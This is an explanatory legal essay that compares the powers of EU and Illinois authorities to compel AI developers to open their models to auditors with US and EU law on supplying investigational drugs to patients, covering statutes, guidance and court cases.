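# Can regulators compel AI developers to give safety auditors access to their models? The law compared with the rules on investigational drugs

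## What would it mean to compel access to an AI model?

Compelled access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model is access that the company behind the model must give by law, or face a penalty or a court order. It comes up mostly in connection with audits, in which a person or body outside the company checks its models, records or safety practices. Most auditors now work with publicly available information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when companies give more access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely learn, and that they have a large say in what the auditors examine and how much of it they publish. A company can refuse to sign such a contract.

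Medicine has an older version of the same problem. An investigational drug is still in testing, and no regulator has yet approved it for general sale. Its sponsor is the company or person responsible for the drug and its trials. Patients who have run out of other treatments sometimes ask for such a drug outside a clinical trial, which is called expanded access in the US and compassionate use in the EU. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a non-profit that works with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an American patient's doctor starts by asking the company, which can refuse. "FDA cannot compel a sponsor to provide expanded access to its drug," the agency wrote in its guidance to industry, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2026). There is no exception for a patient who will probably die within months, and EU law also leaves the choice to the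 company.

As of December 2026, whether an AI developer may refuse an auditor access to its model depends on who is asking and on what authority, because "auditor" covers people in very different legal positions. A drug company may refuse an investigational drug to a dying patient, whose need seems much greater than an auditor's, but it doesn't follow that an AI developer may refuse every auditor.

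The developer is the company that trains the model; EU law calls it the provider. Most of the new rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) describes them as able to reason through complex problems, write software and power agents that use digital tools on their own. US laws usually define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Brundage and colleagues prefer to define it by performance, and count any system no more than a year behind the best. If a developer found a way to train a model with less computation, that model could be among the best in the world and still fall under the computing threshold.

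Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and study its internal workings, so developers guard them against theft. Most customers instead use the model through an API, an interface that lets outside software send queries and receive answers. Model access here means anything from sending queries to inspecting weights, but not reading documents about the model.

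### Who would get the access

Tarn is a hypothetical AI developer with worldwide revenue of €2 billion. It sells a frontier model in Illinois and across the EU, and it has decided to give outsiders no more access to the model than a paying customer has. Four people write to Tarn asking for more access.

One of them works for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, and wants the weights. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Office to evaluate a model to investigate risks on a European scale, or to check whether the developer is obeying the Act when the documents it has supplied leave that unclear (European Commission, *Article 92*). That power has applied since 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 92*). If Tarn withholds the model, it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher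 (European Commission, *Article 101*). Tarn's maximum fine would be €60 million.

The same letter from an Illinois official would not compel access to a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the state's emergency management agency to documents, including incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that a developer uses internally, but it does not empower the agency's staff to test a model. So even "the regulator's own staff" may have a right to the weights or only to a summary, depending on the law.

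Tarn next receives a request from a university computer scientist whom the Commission has appointed as an independent expert, meaning an outside specialist who evaluates a model on the Commission's behalf. Legally, this is almost the same as a request from the AI Office, and Tarn faces the same fine, but it can object to the choice of expert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedure, the Commission is to look at an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared ownership, management or staff. Tarn may send in reasoned observations if it thinks the expert fails the criteria, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment because of Tarn's objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails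 the criteria.

The third letter comes from an audit firm looking for business. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third party every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in the laws of California or New York. Tarn can turn this firm away and hire a competitor, provided that neither Tarn nor the competitor has a financial interest in the other. If Tarn hires nobody, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

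A developer could also refuse access less openly, by hiring an auditor and then withholding materials. The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, but does not list withholding them as a separate ground for penalties. The Attorney General would presumably have to argue that an audit without those materials was not the audit the Act requires. The auditor could not sue under the Act, because it creates no private right of action.

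In the last case, a researcher at an institute asks Tarn for access to the weights to run a promising experiment. Nobody has appointed or hired her to evaluate the model. Tarn can ignore her request, because neither Article 92 nor the Illinois Act has a procedure for researchers to apply to developers. Her best chance is to approach the Commission, which selects experts through open calls and may keep a standing list of them. If it chose her, Tarn would have to give her access, but for the Commission's evaluation rather than her experiment.

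Of these four, the researcher most resembles the patient. Both are private individuals with a serious purpose who ask a company for something it owns, and the company may refuse. The others resemble the patient less because a public authority is asking, has sent someone, or has made hiring someone a legal duty.

### Where the duty would come from

Tarn's position also depends on what kind of obligation it is under. The simplest kind is a standing duty in a statute, which applies to everyone it covers without a request. Under the Illinois audit requirement, for example, large developers must arrange an audit every year from the start of 2028, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

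The EU's power over models also rests on a statute, but it differs in that a developer owes the Commission no access to its model until the Commission adopts a decision about that model. The request has to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a time limit, and mention the fines for failing to comply. The decision must also specify the technical means of access, which can include API access, source code, weights, the machines that host the model, and even everything that the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026. The statute lets the Commission order access but does not require every model to be open to inspection, so a developer could go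 for years without receiving an order.

A government can also make access a condition of something the developer wants. No company has to seek approval for a new drug, but one that wants to sell a new drug must show the regulator its data. AI law has few conditions of this sort. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement covers matters such as addresses, owners and contact persons, and doesn't give anyone access to the model. Such conditions could require more. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments write audit requirements into public procurement, so that a developer could still refuse an audit but would lose the contract.

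On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that included independent audits. The Straits Times called the accord voluntary in its headline, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), but nobody announced a means of enforcing it. Trump was also doubtful about inspection, saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". In December the companies agreed to dates, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor. The pledges remain voluntary (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026), and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

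A company that breaks a promise to give auditors access may suffer only bad press. The simplest way to make the promise enforceable in court is a contract. If Tarn signs an agreement to give an audit firm six weeks of access to its model's weights and locks the firm out after two, the firm can sue. An American court would more often award the firm money than order Tarn to restore access, and a member of the public who had relied on the audit would usually have no claim under the contract.

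Publishing a commitment can have a similar effect if a statute penalizes breaking it. Illinois will require each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework, its written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The statute defines these, broadly, as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks. Suppose Tarn writes that outside evaluators will test every model before release, and then shuts them out. It would face the same penalty for failing to follow its framework as for skipping the audit. A materially false statement that it was following the framework would be a further violation, unless Tarn made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

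Tarn's lawyers will notice that a vague framework is much harder to break than a generous one, and may advise Tarn to keep its framework vague. The EU has a firmer tool. If a developer offers commitments during an investigation, the Commission can make them binding by decision.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and a right to publish. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the company would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Even if a court could enforce the offer exactly as made, Anthropic could still redact that material.

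### Checking the rules and testing the model

So far "audit" has covered two different jobs. Suppose Tarn's framework requires staff to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and requires two directors to sign off on the result. A compliance auditor would ask for the test records and signatures, while a model evaluator would use the model and try to get its help making such a weapon. Tarn could pass the compliance audit with a dangerous model if it ran every test on time but the tests were weak, and it could fail with a harmless model if a director's signature was missing.

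A law can require an audit of a developer's compliance but leave evaluation of the model voluntary. The Illinois Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, comes close to doing this. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) accurately describes the new duty as one to have a third party "audit their compliance annually". The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are. The report does not have to cover what the model can do. Yet the headline of DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require "third-party audits of AI models", and someone who read only that would think the auditors test the models themselves.

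Auditors might eventually get access to the model itself. An auditor who distrusts Tarn's test records could argue that rerunning a few of the tests is the only way to know whether the company followed its own rule, which would make the model one of the "materials reasonably necessary". Tarn would reply that "materials" means records. The wording allows both readings, and nobody has had to choose between them yet because the duty does not begin until 2028.

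The EU deliberately allows the Commission to access a model both to check compliance and to investigate systemic risk. To check compliance, the Commission must first request documents and find them insufficient. This condition does not apply when it is investigating systemic risk.

Compliance audits matter for safety as well as model evaluations. Brundage and colleagues, who define an audit to include both, argue that testing a model in isolation misses a good part of the risk, because harm can also come from weak security, bad decisions inside the company, or a model that the company never releases. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people above all. But the two jobs require different legal powers, and it is unclear from the word "audit" which of them a company has agreed to. Krywko found no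 settled standard for what a rigorous audit involves. The White House timetable has each company "hire an external auditor", wording that covers a firm that reads policies as well as one that tests models.

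## Can a drug company be made to supply an investigational drug in the United States?

A request for an investigational drug is more definite than a request for an audit, because the patient wants one named drug, usually for one course of treatment. US law has detailed rules on when a company may supply the drug, but they leave the company free to refuse. Congress has changed these rules three times since 2016 without limiting that freedom. Some patients have sued, arguing that the company had promised them the drug, but in the best-known of these cases only one group of patients won.

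### From the doctor's letter to the first dose

Suppose a man has advanced liver cancer that no approved drug has controlled, and he is too ill to qualify for a clinical trial. His oncologist has read about a drug in phase 2, the stage at which a company tests a drug on a few dozen to several hundred people who have the disease. She begins by writing to the company.

If the company agrees, it normally sends the oncologist a letter of authorization. The letter lets the FDA consult the company's investigational new drug application (IND), which a sponsor must submit before it tests a drug on people. The IND contains the manufacturing and toxicology data, most of it confidential. Without the letter, according to the FDA, the oncologist would have to supply all of that information herself, and very few doctors could. A company could therefore block a request by withholding the letter, even if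 she had already obtained the drug.

An institutional review board, the ethics committee that protects people in medical research, then reviews the treatment plan and the patient's consent form. A majority of the board normally must meet to do this, but for a single patient the FDA is willing to let the chair or another member decide alone.

The oncologist also sends the FDA a form, which the agency estimates takes 45 minutes to complete. She may start treatment 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency objects, but the FDA usually lets her start sooner. GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a report by Congress's auditor, found that the FDA's main drug centre took a median of three days to allow a non-emergency request for one patient. In an emergency, the oncologist can telephone the FDA and treat the man as soon as an official agrees. She then has five working days to tell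 the ethics board and 15 to send the FDA the paperwork. Once everyone has agreed, the company ships the drug. After the treatment, the oncologist reports the results to the FDA, including any harm.

Under subpart I of part 312, title 21, of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA can allow any expanded access only if it finds that the patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory alternative. A disease is "immediately life-threatening" if it will probably kill within months or is likely to cause premature death without early treatment. The potential benefit must justify the risks, and the risks must be reasonable for someone with that disease. The FDA must also find that supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could lead to its approval or otherwise compromise its development.

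A request for one patient has to meet two more conditions. The doctor must judge that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease, and the FDA must find that the patient cannot get the drug in a trial. The FDA acknowledges that it may disagree with the doctor about the risks because of information in the company's file, and that it usually cannot share that information with the doctor.

Besides this category for individual patients, the regulations have one for "intermediate-size" groups, from two people to several hundred, and one for widespread treatment. For an intermediate-size group, the FDA wants enough evidence of safety to justify a trial with about as many patients, and at least preliminary evidence that the drug works or a plausible reason why it would. For widespread treatment, the company must be testing the drug in a controlled trial designed to support an application for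 the same use, or have finished its trials and be actively seeking approval. As an intermediate-size programme grows, the FDA may ask the company to turn it into a widespread one, but it expects this to happen only when the company is willing to supply more people.

Even if the man with liver cancer meets all of these criteria, the company is allowed, but not required, to give him the drug.

### How often patients are refused, and why

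The FDA itself hardly ever refuses expanded access requests. In fiscal year 2023, the latest year covered by its *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data*, it allowed 2,362 of 2,398 requests for drugs and biological products combined, or 98.5%.

| Type of request, fiscal year 2023 | Received | Allowed | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patient, emergency | 793 | 793 | 100% |
| One patient, non-emergency | 1,549 | 1,521 | 98.2% |
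| Intermediate-size group | 41 | 35 | 85.4% |
| Widespread treatment | 15 | 13 | 86.7% |

The 98.5% figure leaves out patients whom companies turned away, because a doctor typically obtains the company's agreement before sending anything to the FDA. It therefore doesn't measure a patient's chance of getting a drug. GAO found that little was known about how many patients companies turned away. It asked nine manufacturers, and those that had handled single-patient requests from doctors reported receiving from 39 to about 800 of them. Neither the FDA's figures nor a sample of nine companies is enough to estimate a national refusal rate.

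The effect on clinical trials is probably the best reason a company can give for refusing. A patient who can get the drug directly has less reason to join a trial in which he might receive a placebo. The FDA warns that for a disease with only a few hundred patients, even a series of single-patient requests could affect the drug's development. If the trial takes longer to fill, everyone else with the disease waits longer to learn whether the drug works. The FDA checks for this problem before it allows a request, but the company also has to consider its timetable and investors, and it may be more cautious than the agency.

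Limited supply can also be a constraint. A company in early testing may make only enough of a drug for its trials, so treating anyone outside them would use the same stock. The FDA can let the company charge for the drug, but that will not quickly produce more of it. Companies also worry that a patient who is harmed, or the patient's family, might sue. Several states have tried to ease that worry by protecting manufacturers from claims under state law.

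Some manufacturers also told GAO that they feared a clinical hold, an FDA order that stops a company from giving a drug to trial volunteers. People who get a drug through expanded access are often sicker than trial participants, and the FDA might impose a hold if one of them has a bad reaction. Such holds seem to be very rare. The FDA's *Expanded Access* page for industry reports that a review of more than 10,000 expanded-access INDs, connected with over 1,000 companies' development programmes, found two clinical holds. The agency also knows of no case in which side effects seen in expanded access stopped it from approving a drug. A small company with a single product might still decide that even a remote risk is too great.

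The drug may also not work. Manufacturers told GAO that they were more willing to supply drugs in later phases, when they had more data. About 15% of drugs that enter phase 2 eventually win approval, based on the success rates GAO cites from ten years of drug development. The oncologist's patient may accept those odds because he has no better option, but a company that refuses him is usually withholding a drug that will never reach the market.

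### What the company does have to do

Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a company developing a drug for a serious disease has had to publish its policy on expanded access. The policy must say whom to contact, how to submit a request, what general criteria the company uses and how soon it expects to acknowledge a request. It must also link to the drug's entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, the federal register of trials, that contains information about expanded access. Under a 2017 law, the company must publish the policy by the start of its first phase 2 or phase 3 study, or within 15 days after the FDA places the drug in one of certain programmes for promising treatments, whichever comes first.

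A published policy tells a doctor whom to call, which matters when the patient has weeks to live, but it gives her little basis for challenging a refusal. Under the statute, publishing a policy does not guarantee access, and the list of what a policy must contain doesn't seem to prevent a company from adopting a policy of supplying nobody outside its trials. Makers of medical devices don't have to publish a policy.

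The FDA's guidance has consistently left the decision to supply a drug to the company. The agency issued a final version on 22 October 2025 (FDA, *FY 2026 Real Time Report*), replacing guidance from 2016 that was updated in 2017 (Federal Register, 2025). The FDA's training slides on the 2025 version include a true-or-false question about whether the agency can compel a company to supply its drug. A revision dated April 2026, now on the FDA website, gives the same answer: "A sponsor provides expanded access to its drug voluntarily."

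The two versions seem to differ more in their guidance to companies about side effects. AGG's *Let It Grow*, a law firm's summary of the October version, says the FDA "rarely stops INDs" because of results from expanded access. In the April version, the FDA goes further and says it does not intend to refuse or delay an approval, or impose a clinical hold, based solely on an adverse event in expanded access. The word "solely" leaves the agency some room, and guidance does not bind it. Still, the statement directly addresses the fear that manufacturers described to GAO, and the FDA has to rely mostly on persuasion. It can inspect a sponsor's records and halt its trials, but no statute lets it order the sponsor to supply a drug.

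### What the Right to Try Act changed

Campaigners who blamed the FDA for keeping drugs from dying patients tried to remove the agency from the process. About 40 states passed "right to try" laws, and President Trump signed a federal one in 2018. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the federal law created a second, limited pathway that lets companies supply investigational drugs without first getting FDA authorization.

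The Right to Try Act covers patients with a life-threatening disease who have exhausted the approved treatments and cannot take part in a trial of the drug. A doctor must certify this, and the patient must consent in writing. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, the first round of testing in people, and be in active development without a clinical hold. Treatment that meets these conditions doesn't need approval from the FDA or an ethics board. The company must send the FDA an annual summary, but the Act restricts how the agency can use patients' outcomes against the drug when deciding whether to approve it.

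The man with liver cancer might well qualify, but his oncologist would still have to write to the same company, which could refuse. The Act even protects a manufacturer from liability for deciding not to provide a drug under the new pathway. The state laws did not compel manufacturers to supply anything either, which is partly why people whom GAO interviewed in the year before the federal Act doubted that those laws would help patients.

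So the Act removed the need for FDA approval, which very few requests had failed to get, and left the company free to refuse. The FDA's approval rate doesn't count any doctors who never applied because the process looked too daunting, so the Act may help some of their patients. Its protection from lawsuits might also make some companies more willing to supply a drug. But a company that has no spare drug, or that wants to fill a trial, has the same reason to refuse under either pathway.

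In April 2026 Trump ordered the FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration to set up a route under the Act for patients to obtain investigational psychedelic drugs, including ibogaine compounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Accelerating Medical Treatments for Serious Mental Illness* (2026) presents this as a way to speed up treatment. Most psychedelics are controlled substances, which adds a legal barrier that the order could lower. But patients can still get a drug this way only if the manufacturer is willing to provide it, a source told Drug Topics (2026).

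### Patients who went to court

The most famous of the lawsuits was against the FDA, not a drug company. Abigail Burroughs, a 21-year-old student, died of cancer in 2001 after trying without success to get investigational drugs. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs, which sued the agency. The Alliance argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process gives terminally ill patients a right to obtain drugs that have passed phase 1, if no approved drug can help them. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, agreed in 2006, by two to one. The full court reversed that decision in 2007, by eight to two, in *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*. The majority found no such right in the nation's history and traditions, and held that the FDA had a rational basis for limiting access to drugs whose safety and effectiveness were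 unproven.

The court did not have to decide whether patients can force companies to supply drugs, although people sometimes cite this case as proof that patients cannot. The Alliance wanted the government to stop preventing patients from buying drugs from willing companies. If the Alliance had won, a company could still have refused to sell.

Patients who sued companies needed a different argument, and the one that worked came from ordinary contract law. In *Dahl v. HEM Pharmaceuticals*, people with chronic fatigue syndrome had joined a double-blind trial of the drug Ampligen, in which neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug and who was getting a placebo. HEM had promised that those who completed the trial would receive Ampligen free for a year. HEM broke that promise when the trial ended, and the participants sued.

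HEM argued that it owed the participants nothing because they had volunteered and could have left the trial at any time. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument in 1993. It treated HEM's promise as an offer that the participants had accepted by doing what HEM asked, much as someone accepts a reward offer by finding a lost dog. HEM was bound once they had finished the trial, even though they had been free to leave. The court upheld a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a full trial of the case, that required HEM to supply the drug.

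Later plaintiffs had more trouble showing that the company had promised them anything. In *Abney v. Amgen*, people with Parkinson's disease had joined a University of Kentucky trial in which a pump delivered a protein called GDNF directly into the brain. Amgen stopped the trial in 2004, saying that the drug had not proved effective and might be dangerous. Some participants were convinced that it had helped them and asked a court to make Amgen keep supplying it. They relied on the consent documents they had signed, but in 2006 the appeals court refused an injunction because those were agreements with the university's researchers, and the university had not been acting as Amgen's agent.

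In *Gunvalson v. PTC Therapeutics* (2008), the courts considered whether company officials had promised a patient an investigational drug. Jacob Gunvalson, a teenager with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, had not joined an early trial of PTC's drug. His family said the company had led them to believe he could get the drug later. He was then excluded from the next trial because he had not been in the earlier one. A federal judge in New Jersey was persuaded and ordered PTC to provide the drug. The appeals court reversed the order within months because the family had not shown that PTC's encouraging remarks amounted to a clear and definite promise.

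The plaintiff in *Cacchillo v. Insmed*, who had myotonic muscular dystrophy, had taken part in the company's trial of its drug Iplex. She said Insmed had promised to support her if she applied for compassionate use of the drug afterwards. In 2011 the appeals court in New York held that she could bring the case, but it upheld the denial of an injunction because she had not shown that she was likely to prove that Insmed had made such a promise.

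All four cases against companies reached the appeals courts at the preliminary injunction stage, so the judges were assessing who was likely to win rather than giving a final verdict. The rulings are still fairly consistent. HEM lost because it had made a specific promise to people who then did what it asked. The other companies won because the promise was missing, too vague, or made by someone else. Companies can guard against a result like *Dahl* by writing consent forms that promise no drug after the trial. An injunction also binds only the company, so if the FDA had put Ampligen on clinical hold, HEM could not have lawfully supplied it, whatever it had promised.

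The statement that no company can be forced to supply an investigational drug is therefore right about the FDA but slightly too strong about the courts. The FDA has no power to order a company to supply the drug, and a patient has no general right to it, however ill he is, but a company that has clearly promised it may have to deliver it. The statement also omits emergency powers not written with individual patients in mind, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to give priority to certain government orders. Finally, it reflects only the statutes Congress has passed so far. No statute required the companies in these cases to supply the drug, so none of the courts held that a company has a constitutional right to refuse.

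## Can a drug company be made to supply one in the European Union?

EU law also lets a drug company refuse to supply an investigational drug, although the rules are more scattered than the American ones. In the US, the FDA decides whether a willing company may supply the drug. In the EU, each member state decides, using two exemptions from the rule that nobody may market a medicine without an authorisation. Neither exemption lets a state or a patient override a company's refusal. But a company that joins a programme can take on duties to the patients in it, and these go further than anything in the FDA's regulations.

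### Programmes for groups and orders for one patient

Article 83 of *Regulation (EC) No 726/2004* (2004) allows a member state to make an unauthorised medicine available to a group of patients whose disease is life-threatening, or chronically or seriously debilitating, if no authorised medicine can treat them satisfactorily. The medicine must be in clinical trials or under review for authorisation, and must be of a kind eligible for EU-wide authorisation, as new cancer medicines are.

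A state that uses Article 83 must notify the European Medicines Agency (EMA), the EU's drug regulator. After consulting the manufacturer, the EMA's scientific committee may give an opinion on which patients should get the drug and under what conditions. The state must take account of the opinion but doesn't have to follow it. The EMA's page *Compassionate use* says the agency's recommendations "do not create a legal framework" and that member states set their own rules.

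The committee has rarely given such opinions. *Compassionate use*, a set of slides on the website of Slovakia's drug regulator, ŠÚKL, lists five between 2005 and 2019, all for hepatitis C or influenza. The slides also report that few member states seem to notify the Agency of their programmes, as the law requires them to do. The EU therefore has no dependable equivalent of the FDA's yearly count of requests.

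Article 83 allows a company to supply a drug it could not otherwise lawfully put on the market, but it contains no power to take the drug from a company that wants to keep it. The phrase that member states "may make" a medicine available could be misread to mean that the state supplies the drug, but the state usually has none to supply. The article does not state that the company must consent, but consent is necessary because nothing in the article overrides a refusal.

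The other exemption, Article 5(1) of Directive 2001/83, is for a single named patient. It lets a member state exempt a medicine supplied in response to a "bona fide unsolicited order" (quoted by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2022). The order must follow a health professional's specifications and be for a patient under that professional's direct personal responsibility. Because it must be unsolicited, companies cannot use the exemption to promote unapproved drugs. According to EMA's *Questions and answers on the compassionate use of medicines* (2010), the doctor approaches the manufacturer directly. The directive does not oblige anyone to fill the order.

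If the man with liver cancer lived in Vienna, his oncologist would need the company's approval to treat him with the drug but not the Austrian regulator's, according to a guide from the drug company Johnson & Johnson. For a single patient, Austria has gone about as far as the Right to Try Act in removing the regulator, and the company can still refuse. In urgent cases where nobody has set up a programme in advance, the doctor has to explain the urgency and the company "must still agree to supply the medicine", according to another Johnson & Johnson guide to Austria. A drug company has an interest in describing the law this way, but the description fits the legal texts. It also fits the advice to patients in *Compassionate use*, by EURORDIS, an alliance of rare-disease patient groups, which is that the doctor applies to the company and seeks approval from the national authorities.

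Article 83 doesn't expressly forbid member states from passing laws that compel companies to supply investigational drugs. A company would probably challenge such a law as an interference with its property. The better-known national schemes avoid this challenge by placing duties only on companies that choose to take part.

### What a company owes after it has agreed

EU law itself imposes one such duty. Under Article 83(8), once a compassionate-use programme exists, the company applying for authorisation must ensure that patients in the programme can get the drug between its authorisation and its arrival on the market. That period can be long, because companies usually negotiate prices country by country after the EU has authorised a drug. Without the rule, patients could lose access to a treatment just after regulators had authorised it.

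This duty to supply is narrow. It begins only after regulators have authorised the drug, when the drug is no longer investigational. It also covers only people in a programme, which excludes a patient whose doctor placed an order under Article 5(1). A company that closed its programme a month before authorisation could reasonably argue that Article 83(8) had never applied.

Companies have continued early access programmes for varying lengths of time after authorisation, according to a survey covering 2008 to 2011 in EURORDIS's *Early access to medicines in Europe*. The evidence is thin because EURORDIS contacted 64 companies with authorised drugs for rare diseases, heard from 17, and obtained usable data on nine programmes.

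France requires more of companies. Under rules in place since 2021, a company can apply to the Haute Autorité de santé, the public body that assesses treatments, for early access to a promising drug for a serious, rare or disabling disease. The company must undertake to make the drug available within two months of a favourable decision. It must also keep supplying patients who have started treatment, normally for at least a year after the scheme's special funding ends. Unlike the duty in Article 83(8), these duties can apply while the drug is still investigational.

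However, no company has to apply. France makes applying attractive because its public health insurance system pays for the drug at a price the company sets, although the company may have to pay back part of the money later. A company that accepts this money cannot stop supplying its patients just because the scheme becomes inconvenient. In Germany, a company that runs a compassionate-use programme must supply the drug for free.

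The American participants in *Dahl* had to persuade a court that HEM had promised them a year of Ampligen. Under French law, a company that joins the scheme has a continuing duty to supply the drug, so patients don't depend on the wording of a consent form. Neither HEM nor a French company would have owed anyone the drug if it had never entered the arrangement.

### The cancer patients who sued Bulgaria

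Europe's best-known court case on investigational drugs, like *Abigail Alliance* in the US, was about a government that kept patients from getting a drug a company was willing to supply. In *Hristozov and Others v. Bulgaria* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights heard from ten people with cancer. They had tried conventional treatments or been told by doctors that these would not work or were not available in Bulgaria. A private clinic in Sofia told them about MBVax Coley Fluid, an experimental product that a Canadian company was developing and was prepared to provide free in return for data on its effects.

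The Bulgarian authorities refused permission. According to the Court's factsheet *Health*, Bulgarian law allowed the use of an unauthorised drug only if another country had authorised it. Several countries had let patients use MBVax Coley Fluid on compassionate grounds, but none had authorised it for general sale. Article 83 doesn't require authorisation elsewhere, but it only sets out what member states may do, so Bulgaria was entitled to be stricter.

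The applicants argued that the refusal violated their rights to life, to freedom from inhuman treatment, and to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, but the Court rejected all three claims. On the right to life, it held that Bulgaria had rules on unauthorised drugs and that the Convention did not require those rules to take a particular form. On inhuman treatment, it accepted that the refusal had caused distress, but found that withholding a product of unproven safety and effectiveness was not severe enough to qualify.

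The applicants lost their private-life claim by four votes to three, the closest vote in the case. The majority acknowledged that European countries were moving towards allowing unapproved drugs in exceptional cases, but it found no settled common standard and so left states wide discretion. Bulgaria could give weight to protecting very ill people from a poorly understood product and to keeping enough patients in clinical trials. One dissent, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, called the blanket rule "unnecessarily restrictive" for the terminally ill. Another objected that the rule spared the Bulgarian regulator from examining the product at all. The second objection seems hard to answer, because the authorities had turned the applicants down without weighing the risks and benefits for any of them.

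The judges did not have to decide whether a company must supply a drug, because the Convention binds states and the Canadian company was willing to supply it. If the applicants had won, Bulgaria would have had to reconsider its refusal, but the company could still have refused to supply the drug. A future patient might argue that the right to life requires a state to pass a law compelling companies to supply. *Hristozov* makes that argument look weak, since the Court would not even require Bulgaria to let a willing company supply the drug.

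### The reform of 2026

The EU has rewritten its pharmaceutical law. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament reached a political agreement in December 2025 (Council of the EU, *‘Pharma package’*, 2025). Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026, and the new regulation and directive appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) from EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines. Until then, member states will presumably keep using Article 83.

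The compassionate-use rules were in Article 26 of the compromise text of February 2026, which is available on the Dutch government's publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen. EU lawyers revise such texts before publication, so the wording and numbering may have changed. The February text extends compassionate use to single patients as well as groups. It also covers drugs whose makers are about to apply for authorisation, and new uses of already authorised drugs. The Agency would have to publish the notifications it receives from member states, which might show how many programmes exist.

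Article 26 also keeps the duty to patients already in a programme. Under the older Article 83(8), a company might claim that its duty to a patient in Bulgaria ended when it launched the drug in Germany. The February text makes the duty last until the drug is available in the member state concerned, but it still does not require a company to start supplying.

The reform's new supply power covers only medicines that companies already have permission to sell. *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that member states will be able to require companies to supply enough of a medicine to meet patients' needs. This is a big change for a company that would rather not launch an authorised drug in a small country, but it doesn't help a patient who wants a drug still in phase 2.

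### Licensing a patent in a crisis

The EU also adopted a regulation on compulsory licensing in December 2025. A patent normally lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention. The European Commission can now license another manufacturer to use a patent without the owner's consent, but only as a last resort during a crisis that the EU has formally declared. The manufacturer pays the owner. Member states could already grant such licences for their own territory, but now one licence can cover the whole EU.

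A compulsory licence takes away the owner's right to exclude competitors, but it doesn't require the owner to supply the drug. Another manufacturer has to build or adapt a production line, and it may struggle if important details of the process are trade secrets that the patent doesn't reveal. Setting up production of a complicated biological drug could take many months. The new manufacturer would also still need a lawful way to give patients an unapproved drug. In any case, one man's liver cancer is not an EU-wide crisis, so his oncologist could not ask for a licence.

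Some member states can requisition goods in an emergency, as France did with face masks in March 2020. A government could perhaps use such a power to seize stocks of an investigational drug during an epidemic. That would compel supply for the public as a whole, but it would not give individual patients a right to demand the drug.

### Where the EU and the US differ

In both the US and the EU, a patient can get a first dose only if the company consents. Before a company agrees to supply a drug, US law requires slightly more of it, because the Cures Act makes it publish a policy on requests and Article 83 contains no similar duty. Once a programme begins, the rules in the EU are stricter, because Article 83(8) and the French scheme impose statutory duties.

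The rules also vary between EU member states, whereas the FDA applies one set to the whole US. A company willing to supply the same drug to patients in two member states might find that only one allows it, as the Bulgarian applicants discovered.

In an emergency, the US president can apply the Defense Production Act to the company itself, whereas the EU's crisis licence allows another manufacturer to make the drug.

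## Is the drug rule a good precedent for AI audits?

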